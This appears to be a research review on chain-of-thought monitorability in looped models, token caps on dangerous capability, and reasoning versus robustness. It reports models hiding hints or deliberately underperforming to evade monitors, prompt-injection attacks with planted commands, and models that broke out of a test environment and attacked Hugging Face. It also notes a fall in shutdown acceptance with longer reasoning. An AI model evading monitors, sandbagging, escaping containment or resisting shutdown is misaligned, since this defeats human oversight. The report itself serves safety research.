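Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested whether more loops make a chain of thought less revealing. They used two Ouro models from ByteDance, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because they knew of no other open models that reason well and let the user change the number of loops. They ran each model at 4 loops (the default), 6 and 8. Their software gave every token the same number of loops, so depth varied between runs but not between tokens.

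All eight tasks put a hint in the prompt. In five of them (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (knowledge, preferences, and legal judgment), it was an extra condition for the model to consider. A second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and judged whether it openly relied on the hint.

The score allows for questions the model would have got right anyway. If it answers correctly in a share p₁ of runs with the hint and p₀ without it, then at least

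(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. The score is the share of correct answers in which the monitor noticed the hint's influence, divided by this minimum and capped at 100%. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one of four runs without the hint and in all four with it. The hint then accounts for at least three-quarters of the correct answers. If the monitor notices it in two of the four, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%.

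The researchers also ran stress tests, in which the prompt told the model to keep the hint's influence out of its reasoning. On three tasks, the smaller model's score fell sharply under one of these prompts:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

A second stress prompt produced similar declines on these tasks. The health and safety tasks showed no consistent decline. On the three tasks with an extra condition, the chain of thought was about equally revealing at every depth, although the model's final answers gave a monitor much less information.

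In one logic puzzle, the reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times at four loops, 6 times at six loops and never at eight. The final answer was the same in all three cases.

Across 32 combinations of task, model and stress prompt, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in score and the change in either accuracy (−0.13) or length (0.25). This suggests that the deeper runs were not simply worse or shorter, although with only 32 points the study could easily have missed a modest effect of length.

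Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige with six ordinary models that roughly matched it in parameters, layers or effective depth. Under a stress prompt, Nanbeige averaged 79%, while the others ranged from 66 to 79%. Without the stress prompt, Nanbeige averaged 81% and the others 67 to 77%. These results show no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. They are weaker evidence than the Ouro comparison, because the models differ in training data and much else, and Nanbeige loops only twice. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 study by Kuhn, Westover and a coauthor, which found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

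### Reading the state after each loop

If looping moves some reasoning out of the text, a monitor could try to read the model's internal states instead. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tried this on eight small models. The model could write a token after any loop, so they calculated which token it would have chosen if it had stopped there.

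In six of the models, the leading choice for 76 to 89% of the answer tokens was already final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% of choices were final after one loop, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The leading choice switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones, so the loops don't seem to have worked like a chain of thought that gets longer when a problem is difficult.

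Knowing which token the model would write reveals only part of what a loop does. In most of the models, more than 70% of the change in the output probabilities came after the leading token had settled. The model can also use attention to retrieve the internal states when it processes later tokens, so a loop could prepare information for those tokens without changing the current one.

The study also complicates the Ouro result. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, and when Olszowiec and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter base model for six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58%. Wang and colleagues ran Ouro for up to eight loops, twice as many as in training, although its accuracy on their tasks mostly held up. A model trained with eight loops from the start might reveal more of its reasoning than Ouro did, or less.

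### A diffusion model with readable intermediate states

Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, is a more extreme case of computation between readable outputs. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block over many steps. Between steps, it passes along its draft tokens and internal vectors that people can't read directly.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest serial calculation between readable points. If the states between steps are unreadable, the bound at the maximum of 48 steps is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the typical figure is about a third as large. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

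To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers restricted the vectors to information about a few likely tokens at each position. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not reduce performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. A short list of candidate tokens could therefore express everything the model needed to pass along. The tokens above the 3% threshold were mostly guesses at the final text or something close to it.

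Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But it is harder to work out how DiffusionGemma reached an answer, because a later word in the block can influence an earlier one and any word can change between steps.

Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that future models will be as readable as DiffusionGemma. Its design pushes its internal vectors towards those that represent ordinary tokens, and heavy reinforcement learning might make them much more opaque. Still, the experiment offers a practical way to test looped models too, by replacing the hidden state with something readable and checking whether performance falls.

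### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

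Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. He adds that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

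OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought, read on its own, provided less information about the model's behaviour, mostly because the reasoning was shorter and often left out the relevant evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained on some tests.

Astra was also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI told the models to follow a rule when reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose and hide it. The monitor detected fewer than 11% of these cases for Astra and nearly all for Sol.

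However, Astra could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on software. A monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. The depth argument predicts this result for problems too long to solve silently.

### Architecture or capability?

OpenAI argues that a more capable model needs to write less. The company says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. This control grew during reinforcement learning, and across several generations of models it has risen along with their ability to work without a chain of thought. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, so architecture alone can't explain a rise during that stage, though it could affect how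 quickly the model learns such control.

Raschka makes a similar argument about length. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to do equally well, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. A better model may make fewer mistakes and so have fewer to correct in writing.

The critics' best evidence is the size of the jump in time horizon without a chain of thought, which AISI measured for the system card at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general improvement and concludes that something else must have changed. He also notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced control over the chain of thought, but in Astra it increased it. He considers looping one of several possible causes, another being accidental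 training pressure on the chain of thought. AISI cautions that its estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

A factor of two in depth may also matter more than it seems. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study of open models in which each 1.3-fold increase in layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice the depth would give about 2.6 doublings, or a sixfold increase, which is most of the difference between Sol and Astra. But the estimate is uncertain, repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. So the calculation shows only that the "factor of two" statement does not rule out architecture as an important cause.

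The public evidence is not enough to settle the question. OpenAI could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without looping. OpenAI's explanation for the increased control is fairly convincing, but it remains plausible that depth contributed to the jump in silent reasoning, alongside better training.

If OpenAI is right, the outlook for monitoring is arguably worse, because a company that could give up looping is still unlikely to give up capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons, none of which involves architecture: models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

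### A low setting that someone could raise

Many critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

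In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt took part in the outside investigation, which relied heavily on reading the models' chains of thought. He argued that with much deeper hidden reasoning, such agents could have constructed an elaborate false record of what they had done.

Existing looped models give some reason to doubt that developers will want a very high setting. According to the essay on Astra's architecture, Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro used 4, and Loopie, which at 20 billion parameters is the largest published looped model, uses 2. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to justify the extra computation. But these models are all small, and the best number of loops may differ for a leading commercial model.

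Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised more details of Astra's architecture. Neither his essay nor OpenAI's system card revisions up to 29 September 2026 gives the number of loops or even indicates whether the model has any. Outsiders therefore can't check the declared limit on Astra's depth. They don't know GPT-4's depth either, because OpenAI never published its design.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to check such claims without revealing trade secrets. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes, preferably as a multiple of an open model's depth. An outside body could verify the figures without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false figures. Redwood also wants companies to test how well their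 models can evade monitors after being trained to do so, and to publish how they will trade off performance against monitorability.

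## Does a token limit cap what a model can do?

A token budget restricts the whole task, while a limit on depth restricts what a model can work out before it writes each token. Providers already count tokens for billing. The safety argument for a token budget is that a model cannot complete a dangerous task in a deployment that allows fewer tokens than the task needs. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals or on anyone being able to read its reasoning, so it would hold even for a model trying to cause harm.

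Using a token limit to cap what a model can do assumes that each task takes some minimum number of tokens. Some minimum must exist, since an agent that breaks into a company's network has to write commands and read the replies. But to choose a limit, someone has to know roughly what the minimum is, and it has to stay about the same when better models come out.

### Raising the budget

In March 2026, AISI gave recent models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The overall success rate grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that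 succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, halving the cap would lower an attacker's success rate by only about five percentage points.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended these tests to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI made ten attempts at each task. When the text of an attempt exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so the attempt could run far beyond the model's context window. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The score counted the best answer in each attempt.

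Going beyond the usual published budgets helped on some benchmarks much more than on others:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
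| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens.

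On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, which it can't do in a medical conversation. McFadyen and colleagues add that their software or the automatic grader may have hidden some improvement. Either way, lowering the cap from 10 million tokens to 16,000 would have removed almost none of the ability they measured.

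The cyber results are more favourable to the safety argument. The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is small and undefended, and the model starts with initial access. No model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 20 million would have prevented every complete attack AISI has seen on this network. Three of the five models McFadyen and colleagues studied on this test were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's earlier comparison of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also found no plateau.

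### Tokens and human working time

Long tasks tend to need more tokens. AISI compared how long 289 software and cyber tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve them. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These estimates are useful only as orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the fitted law, under which a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

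The pattern appears even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so AISI thinks it reflects work that the task requires and not just waste. This supports the idea that a task requires some minimum number of tokens. But the fewest tokens observed in a successful run give only an upper limit on that minimum, just as the longest observed running time gives only a lower limit on the worst case. The safety argument requires a lower limit on the minimum, a number of tokens that is certainly too few to complete the task.

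Individual tasks can also differ widely from the trend. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' time estimates for coding tasks with the number of tokens agents used on them. Of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task estimated at under 15 minutes. A cap that blocks the typical hour-long task would still allow some tasks of that length.

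A long task also requires more than a sufficient token budget. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the current frontier's 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14 hours. If tokens were the only constraint, then under the power law the horizon would grow at least 20-fold with a 20-fold larger budget, but the estimated increase is only sevenfold. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

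The likely explanation is that models also make mistakes that more tokens do not fix. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found something similar on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than the time people needed, while the models' chance of success fell exponentially, so reliability limited the models more than token use did.

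Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models are taking on larger tasks, and they may also be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. The power law describes the first trend. Whether a higher cap would make a model better at a particular dangerous task depends on how performance on that task changes with compute.

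### How a tested cap weakens

A token cap that prevents today's model from completing a task may not prevent the next model from completing it. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks, and on four of them newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. Newer models also solved harder tasks and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, succeeded more often. These changes were larger and more consistent than the drop in token use.

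What models can do under a fixed token cap can grow quickly. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable over time and low enough to measure. Under that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. By May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, under the same cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the cap.

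This result is hard to reconcile with AISI's later estimate of a 2-hour frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens. One possible reason is that AISI estimates horizons by fitting a curve to tasks of many lengths, so failures on shorter tasks lower the estimate even if a model solves the few longest ones.

Newer models also gain more from large budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the upward trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who tests only at the smaller budget will underestimate both what an uncapped model can do and how fast that is changing. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

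Falling prices weaken any cap set in dollars, and they also let people afford larger token budgets and more runs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and finds that it fell about 13-fold a year on average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

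The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, a high price protects for the shortest time when the ability is new. But estimates vary a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

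### Three hundred runs

Most caps apply to a single run, and people can start another. Small chances of success add up over independent runs. If each run has a 1% chance, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 runs will succeed. In AISI's March tests, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 300 of them would cost around $3,000.

The 1% must be the model's chance on the task in question, which a benchmark average doesn't provide. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its runs across 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, 300 runs will probably solve any given task. If it always solves one task and never solves the other 99, 300 runs still give only a 1% chance of solving a randomly chosen task. If it has a 10% chance on ten of the tasks and none on the rest, 300 runs will almost certainly solve those ten and no others.

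*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies the same problem in curves of success against task length. If some tasks are easier for an agent from the start, these curves can make its risk of failure seem to fall as it works. Researchers need repeated runs on the same task to distinguish this effect from a real drop in risk. Even these runs can all fail together, for instance if the model always overlooks the same flaw.

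Repeating a task also helps much more when someone can recognise a success. An attacker usually knows when an exploit has worked. But if a model with a 1% success rate answers a question 300 times and nobody can check the answers, about three right answers are mixed in with 297 wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models which answers were correct, but only 9.3 when they did not. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick out the best answer, so the lack of a perfect check is only a partial defence.

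Repeated attempts can still fail if the cap is far enough below what the task needs. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark's overall success rate rises smoothly with the token limit because its tasks have different ranges.

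Consider a hypothetical task that half of all runs would complete within 30 million tokens. Suppose the logarithm of the tokens needed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. For a 95% chance of at least one success:

| Cap per run | Chance per run | Runs needed | Tokens in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 50% | 5 | 150 million |
| 10 million | 5.6% | 52 | 520 million |
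| 3 million | 0.045% | 6,700 | 20 billion |
| 1 million | 0.00005% | 6.5 million | 6.5 trillion |

A cap at a third of the usual need only about triples the compute the attack needs, while a cap at a thirtieth makes the attack impractical. The lower rows depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. If one run in 10,000 happened to find a shortcut, 30,000 runs would be enough even with the lowest cap.

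Experiments with a fixed total token budget also support the same conclusion. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten shorter attempts, results on mathematics and software tasks improved only near the largest budgets they tested, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On HealthBench, however, ten attempts raised the share of questions with an above-median answer from 50% to 78%, while lengthening a single attempt hardly helped.

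### Resuming earlier work

The protection in the lower rows disappears if a new run can continue from where the last one stopped. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which uses 3 million tokens and succeeds half the time. Without recovery from mistakes, a single run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing, and needs 30 million tokens to do so. If the agent saves its progress after each stage and makes each attempt in a new run, it needs two attempts per stage on average, or about 20 runs and 60 million tokens in total, and no run exceeds 3 million. A cap of 5 million tokens per run would therefore prevent the single long run but not the series of short ones.

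A model can save its progress just by writing notes or leaving a program on a server. The summaries in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues did something similar within a run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. The later model's provider could not have detected the earlier work by counting its own model's tokens.

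Splitting work across several sessions can even improve the result. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on optimisation problems, where a solution can always get a little better. After the first few summaries of their context, the agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again several times and keeping the best result. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. Three sessions also beat ten shorter ones by 355 points. A cap on each session of a third of the total budget would therefore have pushed users towards a better method, but a cap of a tenth would have made the results worse.

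### The HAWK attack

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case in which a token limit could have changed the outcome. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove where a message came from, and was designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves its effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

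The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, or about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a project cap of $10,000 would have stopped it after about six hours. A 50-million-token run costs $10 on AISI's average, a ten-thousandth of what the work cost, and an evaluator who gave the model only that much would probably have reported that the model could not break HAWK.

A cap on each session might not have worked, because several agents shared the task and exchanged messages. One raised the key idea but dismissed it as infeasible, and another found a way to use it. The limit would have had to cover the whole project, including anything the agents passed on to later sessions. Anthropic also reports only one successful effort, which doesn't establish the minimum cost of such an attack. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost would fall to about 7,700 dollars in a year, but Roodman and Bye measured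 that rate on exam questions and games, not research.

The agents could verify the HAWK attack by running it. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer confirms that the code takes a few hours on a deliberately weakened version of HAWK and says that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. Once such code exists, anyone can run it without a language model. A cap therefore protects a system like HAWK only if every capable model has one, and only until someone finds the attack.

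Anthropic's second result shows that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its token budget. The target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find and gave up. A researcher replied that models tend to consider the problem impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own harness to look for new ideas. After a few more encouraging messages and a billion output tokens, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Later sessions built on reports from earlier ones.

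Nobody could check this attack by running it, because it would need an impossible amount of data. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that pace, checking 300 such results would take them nearly 25 years, so for this kind of research the time needed to recognise a success could limit repeated attempts more than the cost of tokens does.

### Which claims of inability hold up?

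A budget can support a claim such as "this version of the model, with these tools and no saved work, has less than a 1% chance of completing this task within B tokens per run and K runs in total." The claim assumes that the operator can enforce both limits, and it doesn't help with harms that take only a few tokens. It is much harder to defend without the limit on runs or the condition that the model has no saved work.

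Even the narrow claim needs a lot of testing. If a model fails all five attempts, a common number in these studies, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 299 failures without a success to show that the chance is below 1%, and at 1% someone with 300 runs would probably succeed at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 300 runs below 1%, the chance per run must be below about 1 in 30,000. Showing that directly would take about 90,000 failed runs on a single task, which would cost $900,000 at $10 per run.

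Evaluators will therefore have to extrapolate. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, whereas the full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens for each of five runs on 107 tasks. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and evaluators have to predict this correctly to claim that a model can't do a task.

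Testing far above the proposed cap is more informative than testing only at the cap. If a model first succeeds at 30 million tokens, evaluators know how much margin a cap of 1 million leaves and can track whether it shrinks. If the model fails at every budget tested, the cap is not yet what prevents it from succeeding. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to define by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. To support a safety claim, evaluators would also have to let the model resume from partial progress, give it the feedback a real attacker would get, and try hard to prompt it well.

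The tests would have to be repeated for each new version of a model, even if its name stays the same. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's second simulated network in three of ten attempts, after every earlier model and the previous checkpoint had failed.

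## Is a model safer with more computation or with less?

A token limit that stops a model from finishing a dangerous task also reduces the reasoning it could use to notice a trick, check a claim or decide to refuse. Whether the limit makes the model less safe depends on how the model would have used the extra tokens, and researchers have found both benefits and harms.

### Reasoning against hostile inputs

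The first strong evidence for longer reasoning came from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. In one group of tests, the models were told to solve mathematics problems and ignore a marked span of text. The attacker could write anything in that span, and tried to make the model answer 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had planted commands to output the word "COMPROMISED".

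On many of these tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The researchers had not trained the models to resist the attacks or told them what kind of attack to expect. In some cases, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, possibly because a model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

Unlike these tasks, requests for harmful information often have no clear right answer, and even human graders disagree about which replies break the rules. On those requests, the attackers kept finding phrasings that worked, and their success rate did not reliably fall when the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot fix a vague one.

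Later work in 2025 added two qualifications. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most in models that are already robust, which suggests it can't replace training.

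A test on a current model gives an idea of how much reasoning is needed. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna simulated web pages with a short calculation to do and buttons for the possible answers. For example, the model might have to decide whether A is greater than B when A is 2 and B is 3. Each of the 48 tasks had one clean page and two altered ones. In a comment on the altered pages, an outsider claimed either that someone had verified the wrong answer or that the numbers meant something else, such as A standing for −2 and B for −3.

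| Reasoning effort | Correct, clean pages | Correct, altered pages | Correct, altered pages, when told to weigh comments against the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 54% | 69% |
| Low | 100% | 83% | 96% |
| Medium | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| High | 100% | 93% | 99% |

Most of the improvement came at low effort, where the model used only about 30 reasoning tokens per response and the average response time rose from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. A cap of several thousand tokens would therefore preserve this protection, while turning reasoning off to save time would remove it. The calculations are simple, though, and a model may need far more reasoning to detect a false claim in a long contract.

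Li and colleagues' results suggest that attacks would defeat a system that saves computation by reasoning only when its quick first answer is uncertain. The researchers also tested Jev 1.13, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a probability without writing any reasoning. When Jev was at least 95% confident, it was wrong 0.2% of the time on clean pages and 96% of the time on pages that asserted a false answer.

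### Training and safeguards matter more

In tests of complete agents, the choice of model affects how often attacks succeed much more than the amount of reasoning does. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reproduces Anthropic's figures for attacks on agents that operate a computer. A single attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% without it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 0.43% and 0.39%. The success rate was about 30 times lower for Mythos Preview than for Sonnet 4.6, while extended thinking changed it only slightly, and in opposite directions for the two models.

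Safeguards outside the model's own reasoning have a similarly large effect. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attacks succeeded with thinking on and safeguards off. With safeguards on, 0.5% succeeded with thinking and none without. No attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Rates this low make it hard to tell from these tests whether thinking helps.

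In a public competition, 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concludes that robustness depended more on the model family and training method than on general capability.

Reasoning may not help a model that is used only to detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gave Claude and Gemini models a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens and set GPT models to low effort. Every model scored worse with thinking on than with it off, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The study tried only these small budgets, so larger ones might have given a different result.

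### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had.

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly without extended reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. The researchers also sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less with length. The models often reached the simple answer in their reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. Accuracy did not fall on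 standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends on the type of question.

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning, but in only 47% with the most reasoning. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. These are questionnaire answers, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. Longer reasoning had little or no clear effect on most of the other safety questions.

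Recent tests show the same inconsistency. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts to measure how often models put a protected subject first when they had to compare two physical consequences. Higher thinking effort reduced this tendency in several models, but no pattern held for all of them. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to exclude bots. Raising the effort helped only some of the four models tried. Across ten models at medium effort, the more successful ones used fewer thinking tokens (a correlation of −0.75) and concentrated them on the harder puzzles.

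### Length as a symptom

Long reasoning often accompanies bad answers because difficult questions cause both. If that is the whole explanation, capping reasoning would not improve the answers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between runs:

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent's code should pass a test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code fails in four runs out of ten, the average score is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. If the code fails in every run, the error is larger but the incoherence is zero. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would make this second kind of error.

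The researchers sampled Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on the same question or task, the longer half of the runs was clearly more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

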